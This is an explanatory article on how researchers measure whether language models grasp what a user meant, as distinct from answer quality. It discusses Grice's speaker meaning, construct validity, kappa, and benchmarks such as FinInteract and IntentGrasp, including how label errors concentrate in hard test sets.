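# Measuring whether a language model understood what a user meant, separately from how good its answer is

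## What does it mean for a model to understand a request?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that generates text in reply to text. People give it tasks in ordinary language, which nearly always leaves something unsaid, so the model has to work out what a request is for before it can respond usefully. Doing this correctly is called intent understanding. It differs from answering well because a model can write a polished and accurate reply to a question the user didn't ask.

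Suppose someone types, "How do I get rid of the second page of my CV?" Most readers would assume the CV is too long and suggest ways to cut it. That is the *default reading*, the one a reader reaches from the words alone. But this person's CV fits on one page, and her word processor keeps adding an empty page after it. The *intended reading* is that she wants to remove the empty page.

The *requester* is the person who wrote the request and has the need behind it. Her *intent* is what she wants the model to do or tell her, whether or not her words fully express it. The sentence she typed is one *articulation* of that intent. "Why is there a blank page after my CV?" would have been another, and less likely to be misunderstood. A *rater* is anyone else who judges the request or the reply, with only the requester's words as evidence of her need. An intent can have several parts. If the requester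 adds that the file must stay in Word format and that she would rather keep the font, her request contains a goal, a constraint and a preference. Each is an *intent unit*, which a rater can check separately. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) sorts such units into mandatory, important and optional ones before scoring a reply.

Saying that a model understood a user means that it acted on the meaning the user intended. This describes the model's behaviour and leaves open whether the model has any inner experience.

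### What a sentence means and what a speaker means

Paul Grice (1913–1988), a British philosopher of language, drew a now-standard distinction between what a sentence means in general and what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. On his account, speaker meaning depends entirely on what the speaker intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example "Could you close the door?" The sentence has the form of a question, but hearers usually close the door rather than answer "yes".

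Grice's conditions are easiest to see in a case without words. A driver at night flashes her headlights at an oncoming car. She intends the other driver to believe that his lights are off, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it partly because of that recognition. Grice's revised account of 1968 changes the intended effect of a request. The speaker intends the hearer to form an intention to do something, partly because he recognises that the speaker wants it done. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer gave counterexamples to these conditions and proposed replacements. Whichever conditions are right, the recipient still has much the same task of inferring the intention from the signal.

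Grice thought hearers can do this because people in a cooperative exchange expect each other's contributions to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A driver says she is low on petrol, and her passenger mentions a station around the corner. She infers that it is open, although he didn't say so, because his remark would be irrelevant if it were shut. He can cancel the inference by adding that he doesn't know whether it is open. Adding "it's blank" to the CV question would cancel its default reading just as easily.

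Intent is somewhat wider than speaker meaning. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, uses "intent" for the condition that a system's result must meet to satisfy a person's desire or intention. The CV owner may want instructions without technical vocabulary even if she never meant to communicate that. This preference is still part of her intent, so a reply full of jargon would not fully satisfy it.

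### Three steps between a request and a reply

To reply well, a model has to recover the intent from the words, have the knowledge or skill to serve that intent, and express the result in a form the requester can use. Each step can fail by itself. A model that recommends dropping old jobs from the CV has failed to recover the intent. If it recognises that the blank page is the problem but sends her to a menu command that does not exist, it lacks the knowledge. If it has the right fix but buries it in the ninth paragraph, or writes in a language she cannot read, it has failed to express the result usefully. All of these replies are bad, but only the advice about old jobs shows a failure of understanding.

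Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026) formalize much the same division in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, for messages that one LLM sends to another. In their account, the sender expresses an intended task in a message, and the receiver reconstructs a task from that message and then acts. An interpretation failure occurs when the reconstructed task is not equivalent to the intended one. A capability failure occurs when the receiver reconstructs the right task but its action scores below the pass mark.

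Separate trials distinguish failures of interpretation from failures of skill. In one, the receiver gets the message and picks the matching task from a short list of similar tasks, with an option for "none of these". In the other, it carries out the message without seeing the list. A weakness of this design is that picking the right reading from a list may be easier than arriving at it unaided. Separating the two failures is still useful because they have different remedies. Rewording messages according to predicted risk cut interpretation failures by 44 per cent relative to the original messages, but rewording cannot supply a skill that the receiver lacks.

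*Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026) applies a similar split to single replies from models that handle speech. It uses three yes-or-no judgments, scored 1 or 0: L for replying mainly in the user's language, I for addressing the right person and request, and C for content that fits the facts and constraints. The overall score is L × I × (1 + C) / 2. A reply in the user's language that addresses the right request but has faulty content therefore scores one half, while a reply to the wrong request scores zero even if its content is flawless. The separation is imperfect because the I judgment also requires an appropriate form of reply, so some failures of expression count as failures to understand intent.

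A model may recover a user's intent without acting on it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, wrote messages in which someone shares a finished object, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. Both versions ended with the same words, and only an earlier clause indicated the intent. Kwon then trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The classifier identified the intent every time, even for phrasings absent from its training, where a word-counting baseline did no better than chance. Yet when the user wanted recognition, the model's ordinary replies gave it only 65 per cent of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback.

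Three of the six models that Kwon compared showed this failure. Kwon's study is a single-author preprint that tested small models, mostly on templated messages. A classifier's success also shows only that information is present inside a model, not that the model uses it. Under a behavioural definition, the unwanted feedback counts as a failure to understand either way, so the distinction matters mainly to people trying to fix the model.

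### Understanding and quality as separate properties

*Answer quality* is how fluent, polite, complete and factually accurate a reply is, regardless of whether it serves the requester's intent. Replies to the CV question fall into four kinds, depending on whether the model understood the request and whether the answer quality is high or low.

| | Answer quality high | Answer quality low |
|---|---|---|
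| **Intent understood** | Clear, correct steps for removing the blank page | An attempt to remove the blank page through a menu command that does not exist |
| **Intent missed** | Well-organised, sound advice on cutting a two-page CV to one | Rambling advice on cutting the CV, with a false claim that employers reject anything over a page |

A single overall grade works acceptably for the top left and bottom right cells, where understanding and quality rise or fall together, but causes problems in the other two. Hao and colleagues give a real example of a polished miss. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was asked to summarise an article that was not attached, and wrote a tidy summary of an article it had made up. In their other example, the model was asked for explorers from Spain who had circumnavigated the globe and named Ferdinand Magellan, who was Portuguese. This example is less clean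 because Hao and colleagues treat the reply as factually accurate, but Magellan died in the Philippines in 1521, before his expedition got home.

A model can answer the question a user meant to ask and still get the answer wrong. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) imagine a model whose economic training data stop in 2020. When asked about economic conditions in 2023, it gives the same outdated answer however the question is phrased.

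### From an idea to a score

Understanding is a *construct*, a property that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the example of socioeconomic status. A person's income, wealth, education and occupation are all evidence of their status, but none of them is the status itself. The procedure that turns a construct into a number is its *operationalization*. The simplest kind uses a *proxy*, a quantity that researchers measure in place of the construct because it is easier to obtain, such as income in place of socioeconomic status.

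Jacobs and Wallach give an example of how badly a proxy can fail. American health-care software meant to find the patients with the greatest care needs used the cost of their care as the proxy. Black and white patients with comparable past needs had very different past costs because they had different access to care. In one such model, Black patients were only 18 per cent of those selected for extra help. The inference from cost to need would fail even if the cost data were accurate.

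*Validity* is how well a score reflects what it is meant to measure and supports the uses people make of it. Freiesleben (2026) describes establishing validity as the problem of linking a theoretical capability to its measurement, in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. Jacobs and Wallach argue that validity is a matter of degree. Validity differs from *reliability*, which is whether repeated measurements agree. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable, but its readings are wrong. For intent understanding, a central part of validity is *discriminant validity*, evidence that the score does not merely reproduce answer quality.

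Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend defining a concept explicitly before building an instrument to measure it, so that people can argue about the concept separately from the procedure. For example, understanding a request might be defined as giving a reply that serves the need the requester later confirms. Kunievsky and Evans instead define understanding by whether answers stay consistent when the wording changes and shift when the purpose changes. A common material for these instruments is the *gold intent label*, a recorded statement of a request's intent that researchers treat as correct when they score a model. The label may not match what the requester meant, because someone else may have written it.

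Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often use an *LLM judge*, a large language model that scores or compares the replies of other models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) prints its judge's instructions in full. The judge receives only the request and one response, and rates how well the response answers the request from 1 (broken) to 7 (excellent). The scale marks down a reply that drifts off the question, but the judge has only the question's wording to go on. Sound advice on trimming a CV could therefore earn a 7 from a judge that has no record of the blank page. This limitation would be a serious fault in a measure of understanding, though it isn't one in an instrument for detecting damage to output quality.

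Checking a judge, human or machine, means comparing its verdicts with someone else's, and raw agreement flatters. Suppose two raters each mark 80 of 100 replies "understood" and 20 "missed", and they give the same verdict on 84. If they had assigned those marks independently and at random, they would still have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the replies. *Cohen's kappa* removes that part:

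kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so 84 per cent agreement here is only half of the possible improvement over chance. In Kwon's study, an automatic word-list check matched the majority of three human raters on 88 per cent of replies, for a kappa of 0.74. The two raters other than Kwon agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.70. Kappa measures only agreement, so two raters who share the default reading of the CV question will agree perfectly and both be wrong about what the requester wanted.

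### Requests with no single correct reading

Scoring a model's understanding means comparing its reading of a request with the right one, and sometimes there isn't a right one yet. Ram and colleagues distinguish three kinds of unspecified detail, which can be illustrated by a request for a poem for a colleague's farewell. A detail is *underconstrained* if any reasonable choice would satisfy the requester, who may not care whether the poem rhymes. It is *underexpressed* if she has a requirement she didn't state, such as needing eight lines so that the poem fits on a card. It is *indeterminate* if she has no view until she sees a draft, as may happen with tone, and then accepts some drafts and rejects others.

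Only the underexpressed detail reflects a preference the user already has, which the model could infer. Marking a model wrong about the rhyme penalises it for missing a preference the user doesn't have. Marking it on the tone is even stranger, because the user will form that preference only after reading the reply.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, describe such a case. A user wants a personal essay about a hard lesson, dislikes the neutral first draft and asks for "a unique tone", but doesn't know which tone when the assistant asks. The user finds an emotional draft too much and a cooler one too distant, and only after several more turns settles on an essay that is personally revealing but emotionally restrained. Kim and colleagues represent an intent as a tree that runs from broad wishes to specific ones. Users can express only the branches they have already reached. In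 this representation, Kim and colleagues assume that the specific wishes were latent all along and that nobody abandons one after discovering it. They concede that some users instead construct an intent from what the assistant shows them. When that happens, the reply may closely match the final intent as much because the model influenced that intent as because it understood it.

A definite intent can also change during a conversation. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, treat an intent as a task plus a set of details, and let simulated users reveal a detail, revise one or switch to a related task. Every conversation ends on a problem from an existing benchmark, so the original answer key still applies. On 200 school mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 scored 99.0 per cent when it got the whole problem at once and 80.5 per cent when the same problem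 arrived after six such changes. The drop may not be due only to misunderstanding, because a longer conversation can hurt a model's performance in other ways. Because the intent can change between turns, a gold intent label has to specify the turn it applies to, as when a user asks for a restaurant in New York and later narrows the request to Brooklyn.

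## Why is a good answer not proof of understanding?

Someone who asks "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" could want the company total or the figure for its apps. For 2023, Meta (2024) reported a total of $46.75 billion. Its Family of Apps segment, which includes Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earned $62.87 billion, and its virtual- and augmented-reality segment lost $16.12 billion. A model could reply with either the total or the apps figure and be correct, but checking its answer against Meta's accounts wouldn't show whether the person wanted that number.

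The Meta question comes from *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026), a test built around this problem. It contains 173 ambiguous questions about company filings in English and Chinese. Each question has a default reading and an intended reading, and a grader can verify the answer to either in the filing. A hidden line of context specifies which reading the imagined user intends. For the Meta question, the context specifies total company results under American accounting rules, so the intended answer is $46.75 billion. Wang and colleagues treat the segment's $62.87 billion as the default answer.

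Most question-answering benchmarks store a single "gold" answer per question, which they treat as correct. A model can match that answer because it worked out what the user meant, or because it assumed the most likely meaning and whoever wrote the answer key did too. It gets the same score either way. Wang and colleagues call this the "single-gold illusion".

### The same answers graded twice

Wang and colleagues had both a default and an intended answer for every item, so they could grade the same replies twice. GPT-4o received each question with a passage containing both answers and could not ask questions. It scored 37.0 per cent (64 of 173 items) when graded against the default answers, but 12.1 per cent (21 items) when graded against the intended ones.

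That factor is the largest in the study. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 10.4 per cent against the default reading and 6.4 per cent against the intended one. The smaller GPT-5-mini scored zero on both because it kept asking for details instead of answering, although nobody was there to reply. Scoring against a single gold answer gives no credit for noticing the ambiguity, so a model that asks for clarification gets the same zero as one that writes nonsense.

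To test whether someone writing an ordinary benchmark would record the default answer, Wang and colleagues gave five annotators the question and the passage without the context, and asked what gold answer they would write down. The annotators chose the default 66 per cent of the time and the intended reading 34 per cent. All five agreed on 93 per cent of the items, and they reported noticing a second defensible answer less than 8 per cent of the time. Still, a third of their key would have been intended answers, so the 37.0 per cent is a score on a key that these annotators would not have written.

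The models could serve the user's intent once they were told what it was, so a lack of financial knowledge does not explain their low scores. When Wang and colleagues supplied the context, GPT-5 answered 95.4 per cent of the items correctly and GPT-4o 93.1 per cent, while two open models, Qwen3-30B and Qwen3.5-35B, reached 90.2 and 91.9 per cent. The models were also given the evidence for both answers, so they only had to pick the figure that fitted a description.

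### When the models could ask

In the main test, a model had up to ten rounds to search the filings, ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions, and answer. GPT-5 played the user, replying "yes", "no" or "I don't know" based on the hidden context. With the option to ask questions, GPT-5's own accuracy on the intended reading rose from 6.4 to 20.2 per cent, and it now gave the intended answer more often than the default answer, which it gave 12.1 per cent of the time.

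Few other models did better when they could ask questions as well as search. The best score with both on all 173 items was 28.9 per cent, by Qwen3.5-35B, which had scored 35.8 per cent with search alone. GPT-4o fell from 12.1 to 4.6 per cent. In a pilot with newer models on 50 items, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 46 per cent with search alone and 44 per cent when it could also ask, while Gemini 3.5 Flash improved from 6 to 30 per cent.

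GPT-4o lost ground even though it asked a question on 99 per cent of the items. Its questions nearly always touched on the right kind of ambiguity, but only 4 per cent of its first questions focused mainly on it (6 per cent for GPT-5). Most of the others combined it with something else, typically the reporting period. In this condition, 87 per cent of GPT-4o's errors were refusals to commit to a figure after the simulated user had already replied, such as a request for the exact period. These refusals failed the user, but they did not mislead her as a confident answer to a different question would.

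When Wang and colleagues required models to ask four questions before answering, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 20.2 to 1.5 per cent and GPT-4o's fell to zero. They attribute this to low-value questions using up the ten rounds, so the drop is partly a result of the test's round limit. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for GPT-5 in *InteractComp*, whose method FinInteract extends. Their test questions describe an obscure thing in terms that also fit a famous one, and GPT-5's accuracy doubled from 20 to 40 per cent when it had to ask eight questions. The tasks differ, but together the results show that compulsory questions do not always hurt GPT-5's accuracy.

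The yes-or-no format may also have lowered some models' scores. Wang and colleagues concede that GPT-5-mini scored zero in the main test partly because it did not follow the procedure, asking open questions and rarely committing to an answer. When they let the simulated user reply freely to such questions on 50 items, GPT-5-mini still got none right, so the restriction on replies cannot fully explain its score.

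Two people with financial training tried 50 of the items and scored 30.0 per cent. They could see both figures and ask one yes-or-no question per item. The models had more questions, so the comparison is loose. Still, a score of 20 or 30 per cent may reflect how hard it is to find one particular hidden distinction with one question, and is not obviously a sign of poor understanding by human standards.

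In another pilot on 50 items, a more structured procedure raised GPT-5's accuracy from 34 to 46 per cent, a gain of six items. GPT-5 had to check each question against five kinds of ambiguity, ask about anything unclear, and hold back its answer until everything was settled. Wang and colleagues introduced these three changes together, so the gain may come from better questions or from the rule about when to answer.

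### How far the factor of three carries

The factor of 3.1 comes from a deliberately selected set of questions. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini made ten attempts at each without seeing the context. Wang and colleagues discarded a question if two or more attempts gave the correct answer for the intended reading. This removes questions where a model would have guessed what the user meant without the context, which lowers accuracy on the intended reading.

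The filter rejected only 1.5 per cent of the items that reached it, however. A larger influence is the design itself, in which the intended reading is never the default one. Real users often mean the obvious thing. Suppose a share *p* of the people asking these questions mean the default and the rest mean the other reading. GPT-4o's replies would then give the following share of people the figure they wanted:

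share served = *p* × 37.0% + (1 − *p*) × 12.1%

In a hypothetical population where nobody means the default, the share is 12.1 per cent and the default key inflates it 3.1 times. If half the people mean the default, the share is 24.6 per cent and the factor falls to 1.5. If 80 per cent do, the share is 32.0 per cent and the factor is 1.2. Nobody knows the true proportion, *p*, because no real person sent these questions and GPT-5 assigned the intent.

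The sample is also small and lopsided. Of the 173 items, 120 are in Chinese, and many of those depend on a few distinctions in Chinese company accounts, such as whether profit includes the share belonging to minority shareholders. For some models, accuracy differed greatly between languages. When it could ask questions, GPT-4o got 13.2 per cent of the English items right and 0.8 per cent of the Chinese ones. Of all the items, 157 are about which part of a company or which definition of a measure the user means. Nine are about how a company recognises revenue, seven are about time periods and none are about original versus amended filings, although Wang and colleagues list all five as kinds of financial ambiguity.

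Wang and colleagues define the default as the reading a non-expert would assume, but the Meta item fits that definition badly. Meta put the total of $46,751 million in the opening table of its press release, under "Income from operations", and the $62,871 million much further down, in a breakdown by segment. A non-expert would surely take the total. If so, a model could get this item right by copying the most prominent number, without considering what the user meant.

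The two experts who reviewed the items judged only whether the default was *plausible* for a non-expert. Wang and colleagues themselves found a related fault. In most of the nine items on revenue recognition, neither answer was the total that a non-expert would assume. The choice of labels directly affects the headline figure, because swapping the labels on an item moves a reply from one column to the other.

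Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in AmbigQA, an older set of general-knowledge questions with several accepted answers. On 200 of these, GPT-4o gave an accepted answer 84.0 per cent of the time and the one designated as intended 39.0 per cent, a factor of 2.2. This replication is weaker than it looks, because the factor was still 2.1 when they picked the intended answer at random, and no model or person could guess a random pick. Much of the ratio therefore reflects how many accepted answers each question has.

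None of these objections affects the more basic finding that the same replies earned very different scores under two defensible answer keys. However common or rare the problem is, a high score on one key cannot establish that a model understood the people asking.

### True figures that answer another question

*Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in questions about Indian mutual funds, where the correct answer could be computed for every reading of a question. One large fund returned 14.72 per cent a year over three years to investors who bought it directly and 13.97 per cent to those who bought it through a distributor. Both figures are the fund's return, and the right one depends on how the user bought the fund.

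In one test, a lookup tool gave the model a single record with a vague field name. GPT-4.1 was asked for the net inflow into a category of funds. It received a figure labelled "growth" and reported a net inflow of 84,955 crore rupees (a crore is 10 million). That figure was the monthly change in the funds' assets, which also depends on market movements. The actual inflow was 29,329 crore. Three models gave 96 wrong answers across 126 replies of this kind, compared with 7 when they saw every candidate figure with a proper label. Comparing the reply with its source would not reveal the error, because the number is in the record.

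The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did better. Given labelled figures for both ways of buying a fund, they pointed out in every scored reply that the choice between them was open. Column order still strongly influenced which figure the models put first. In 130 of 145 replies that gave both figures, the one from the table's first column came first, and swapping the columns changed which came first in 61 of 84 matched pairs. An investor may therefore see her own return first because of the table's layout. Yadav and colleagues designed the tests to show how such failures arise and do not estimate how often they occur in practice.

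A poor score doesn't prove misunderstanding either, because a question can have several reasonable readings but only one gold answer. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) reports an audit of two benchmarks in which models answer questions about pictures. The audit classed 59 per cent of the questions in E-VQA and 47 per cent in InfoSeek as ambiguous. For example, "How big can this plant become?" might refer to height or diameter, and a model that gives the diameter loses the point if the annotator was thinking of height.

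Human graders face the same difficulty when they compare replies without an answer key. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) wrote context for vague queries, including who was asking and why, and gave it to the human or model judges. This sometimes reversed which of two models came out ahead. Judges with the context also relied less on surface features such as style.

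### Equal quality, unequal understanding

Treating a good answer as proof of understanding has the most serious consequences when one group of users means the default reading more often than another. Suppose 100 people in group A and 100 in group B send a system the same ambiguous question. The system always answers the default reading, which 80 people in group A and 50 in group B intend. Every reply is fluent, polite and true, but the other 20 people in group A and 50 in group B get an answer to a question they didn't mean to ask.

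| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People asking | 100 | 100 |
| Fluent, true replies | 100 | 100 |
| Replies that match a key of default answers | 100 | 100 |
| Replies that serve the intended reading | 80 | 50 |

The two groups score the same on any measure of answer quality, and on a benchmark that uses the default as its gold answer. Yet the system acted on what people meant 80 per cent of the time in group A and 50 per cent in group B. An auditor looking for unequal treatment would find none, because everyone got the same reply. An overall average of these rates would also hide most of the gap. If group A made up 90 per cent of users, the average would be 77 per cent, close to group A's figure.

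The 80 per cent is the share of group A who happened to want what the system always gives, so it is no evidence that the system is good at interpreting requests. A rival system might ask each person which reading they mean and always act on the reply, but get one figure in ten wrong. It would identify what everyone in both groups meant and give 90 per cent of each group a correct answer to their own question. It would still rank second if the two systems were judged only on whether their statements were true.

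Real models have defaults that suit some users better than others. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. When the instructions demanded a single answer, 74.5 per cent of the replies to English prompts assumed American rules, and 53.3 per cent of the replies to Chinese prompts assumed China's. An accurate account of American unemployment insurance is little use to someone in Manchester who has just lost her job. Someone living in Chicago who asks in Chinese may get an account of China's rules when she needs the American ones.

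The demand for one answer matters a lot because, without it, replies to English prompts often stayed general or compared several countries. *LUCid* (2026) describes a similar tendency in questions that depend on where the user is. Models that knew nothing about the user mostly assumed an American or other Western location instead of asking.

Wang and Suresh measured which country the models assumed, but not which country the people writing in each language would have meant. Their percentages therefore correspond to the system's fixed habit in the example. Real figures corresponding to the 80 and the 50 are still missing, and finding them would require a record of what the users in each group intended.

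## Can understanding be scored against labelled intents?

The usual record of what a user meant is a gold intent label. An annotator may pick it from a closed list of categories, write it as a sentence, or list the separate units of the intent. Each form needs its own scoring method.

### Categories, sentences and units

In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) give a model a customer's opening message and a closed list of possible intents, and the model has to write out the one that fits. It scores a point only if its answer exactly matches the annotator's label. This scoring takes little effort and doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, so small effects show up. Zhang and Yu, who work at Amazon, trained a model on messages to human agents and tested it on 1,357 real messages to chatbots, which tend to be blunter and less grammatical. Adding terse and formal rewrites of the training messages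 raised accuracy by 2.9 per cent in relative terms. Training on the terse rewrites alone lowered it by 2.6 per cent.

Plain accuracy can hide failures on rare intents. Suppose 90 customers ask for their balance and 10 report a stolen card, and a model labels all 100 messages "balance". Its accuracy is 90 per cent, although it missed every stolen-card report. *A survey of joint intent detection and slot-filling models* (2021) describes an alternative, the macro-average, which scores each intent separately and averages the scores. The model's recall is 100 per cent for balance requests and 0 per cent for stolen-card reports, so its macro-averaged recall is 50 per cent.

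Intent labels written as sentences can cover intents that a fixed list leaves out, but scoring against them requires deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. In *Act2Intention* (2026), models infer a phone user's intent from her actions on the screen. One of its three scores, BLEU-4, measures overlap in short runs of words, so "delete the blank sheet at the end" would score low against the label "remove the empty page after the CV". *Small Models, Big Results* (2025) instead uses a model that estimates whether one sentence follows from another, and averages the results for both directions. Both directions are necessary because "book a flight" follows from "book a flight to LAX", but not the other way round.

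*Small Models, Big Results* also scores intent units, with a method called BiFact. An LLM splits the gold intent and the model's version into units, each a separate fact, and compares them. The request "Get me on a flight to LAX on Friday, aisle seat if possible" has four units: book a flight, to LAX, on Friday, preferably in an aisle seat. If the model's version is "book a direct flight to LAX on Friday morning", three of its five units match.

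Precision = matching units / units in the model's version = 3/5 = 0.60

Recall = matching units / units in the gold intent = 3/4 = 0.75

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.90 / 1.35 = 0.67

Precision falls when a model invents requirements, and recall falls when it misses real ones. F1 combines the two but gives every unit equal weight. A model that understood "an aisle seat on a Friday flight to Las Vegas" would have the wrong city but still match three of its four units and score 0.75, higher than the model that had the right city. One remedy is to weight the units by importance, as Hao and colleagues do.

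A stricter rule requires the model to get every unit right. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) tests assistants that can question a user, and its Recovery measure records whether the assistant established all the hidden requirements before it acted. Both flight models would fail under such a rule and get no partial credit. Scoring rules for requests with several intents differ in the same way. According to *A survey of joint intent detection and slot-filling models*, some researchers count a prediction as correct if it includes any of the gold labels, and others only if it includes them all.

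### From flight bookings to IntentGrasp

Early datasets each covered one kind of business. ATIS (1990) contains questions about air travel, and Banking77 (2020) contains questions from bank customers. Yin, Li and Carenini (2026) point out in *IntentGrasp* that labels in such datasets are usually one to three words long and can be impossible to understand outside their dataset. For example, the label "uses" in a dataset about academic citations means that the writer is using data or methods from the cited paper.

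In May 2026, Yin and colleagues released IntentGrasp, which combines 49 English datasets from 12 domains, including daily life, teaching, toxic speech and news. They rewrote about 2,000 labels as full clauses, then turned every item into a multiple-choice question with up to ten options. The options include every correct intent, plus other labels picked at random from the same dataset. Some questions have several correct answers, so each reply gets an F1 score.

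The full test, the All Set, has 12,909 cases, and a harder Gem Set has 470. Yin and colleagues tested 20 models, and none reached 60 per cent on the All Set or 25 per cent on the Gem Set.

| Model | All Set F1 (%) | Gem Set F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.7 | 21.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.3 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.7 | 11.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 49.4 | 3.0 |

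To save money, Yin and colleagues ran the proprietary models on three samples of 470 cases instead of the whole All Set. Seventeen of the 20 models scored below 15.2 per cent on the Gem Set, the score expected from random guessing, while the researchers estimate human performance at 81.1 per cent. Whether this large gap in scores reflects a gap in understanding depends largely on how they chose the 470 cases and where the human figure comes from.

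### What a hard set collects

The Gem Set consists of cases that all 11 open-source models got wrong on their first run, with some removed to balance the domains. Those 11 make up most of the 17 models that scored below chance, and their low scores follow directly from how the cases were selected. Some of the failures also depended on the order of the options. When Yin and colleagues shuffled the options, the small model Olmo3 7B went from 0.2 to 8.4 per cent.

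The other six were proprietary models that played no part in the selection, so their scores are more informative. A model that guessed at random would score around chance, so one that scores lower must favour particular wrong options. The question may be deceptive in a way that misleads different models in the same way, or the gold label may be wrong. If an annotator recorded the wrong intent, every model that reads the request correctly will choose an option that the key marks as an error. Selecting the cases that all models fail therefore concentrates the annotators' mistakes along with the hard questions.

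A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a test has 10,000 cases and 5 per cent of the labels are wrong. All the models fail 60 per cent of the wrongly labelled cases and 3 per cent of the correctly labelled ones.

Mislabelled cases in the hard set: 500 × 0.60 = 300

Sound cases in the hard set: 9,500 × 0.03 = 285

Mislabelled share: 300 / (300 + 285) = 51%

About half of the hard set would be mislabelled, even though 95 per cent of the labels in the full test are right. That share depends heavily on the assumption that all 11 open models failed the same 3 per cent of the correctly labelled cases. The true figure may well be higher, because the models averaged only 39 per cent on the All Set. If it were 20 per cent, the hard set would contain 1,900 correctly labelled cases and the mislabelled share would be 14 per cent, still nearly three times the rate in the full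 test.

The true share for IntentGrasp is unknown. Fresh annotators could estimate it by relabelling about a hundred Gem Set cases without seeing the existing labels. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (July 2026), which compares 41 models, cites IntentGrasp, but nobody seems to have published an independent relabelling. Until someone does, the All Set scores are safer evidence about the models than the Gem Set scores.

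The human figure of 81.1 per cent doesn't help, because no humans took the test. Yin and colleagues estimated it mainly from how well the annotators of the source datasets had agreed with one another. Only 20 of the 49 datasets, covering 5,125 of the 12,909 cases, have a number, and those numbers measure different things. Several are kappas, which are not comparable with an F1 score. One is the accuracy of a model, and a dataset of emotional conversations counts as 100 per cent because an expert labelled it by hand.

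The 81.1 per cent estimate is for the All Set. The same method gives 83.3 per cent for the Gem Set, which would mean that people find the hard cases slightly easier, because it assigns each case the average for its source dataset, however confusing the case is. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is an imperfect substitute for testing people. If half the Gem Set were mislabelled, a person who understood every request would score only about 50 per cent on it.

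### What the fine-tuned models learned

Yin and colleagues also trained two small models on 262,759 further examples from the same datasets. The smaller one, Qwen3-4B, improved from 38.1 to 70.5 per cent on the All Set and from 3.6 to 32.5 per cent on the Gem Set. It outscored every proprietary model in the study. They conclude that the training substantially improves intent understanding, but the model could also have learned how each dataset's annotators apply their labels.

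A second experiment helps to separate these explanations. Yin and colleagues left one domain out of the training and then tested the model on it. The gains for Qwen3-4B on the All Set, in points, were very uneven:

| Domain | Gain after training on all domains | Gain with this domain left out |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic response | 50.4 | 1.0 |
| Daily life | 37.5 | 4.9 |
| Coronavirus questions | 34.6 | 15.5 |
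| General | 33.4 | 24.2 |
| Teaching | 18.8 | 13.0 |
| News | 7.2 | 1.3 |

The model improved on all 12 unseen domains, so some of what it learned carries over, but it gained less than 2.5 points in seven of them. The largest carry-over was to the "general" domain, where one of the two datasets also covers daily life, the domain that supplies over half of the test cases. Elsewhere, most of the improvement required examples labelled under the same scheme, as did nearly all of the improvement in the empathetic-response data.

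The fine-tuning results also suggest that the Gem Set is not mostly random error. A model cannot learn an annotator's random mistakes from other examples, so if it can learn to answer nearly a third of the cases, many of those labels must follow a consistent pattern. That pattern may still be a convention of the dataset that a requester would not recognise as her intent.

### What a label leaves out

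In IntentGrasp the right answer is always among the options, but outside a test people want things that nobody has listed. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Search Arena* when they sorted 24,069 conversations between members of the public and models that can search the web. Three of the researchers made free notes on 100 English prompts, then met to group the notes into nine categories, such as factual lookup, recommendation and guidance. One category is "Other", for messages like "pizza." that fit nowhere else.

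They also allowed a prompt to have a second label, because people often want two things at once. When annotators labelled 100 prompts independently, their kappa was 0.65 for the main label and 0.79 when a match between any of their top two labels counted. Part of that increase is automatic, since two labels give two chances to match, but it still suggests that annotators sometimes saw the same two intents in a prompt and ranked them differently. A test with one gold label per request would mark one of those rankings wrong.

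GPT-4.1 labelled the rest of the collection for about 20 dollars. On 150 prompts in English, Russian and Chinese, its labels agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.81 by the top-two standard, about the same as the agreement between annotators. However, the categories came from English prompts alone, while the collection covers some 70 languages.

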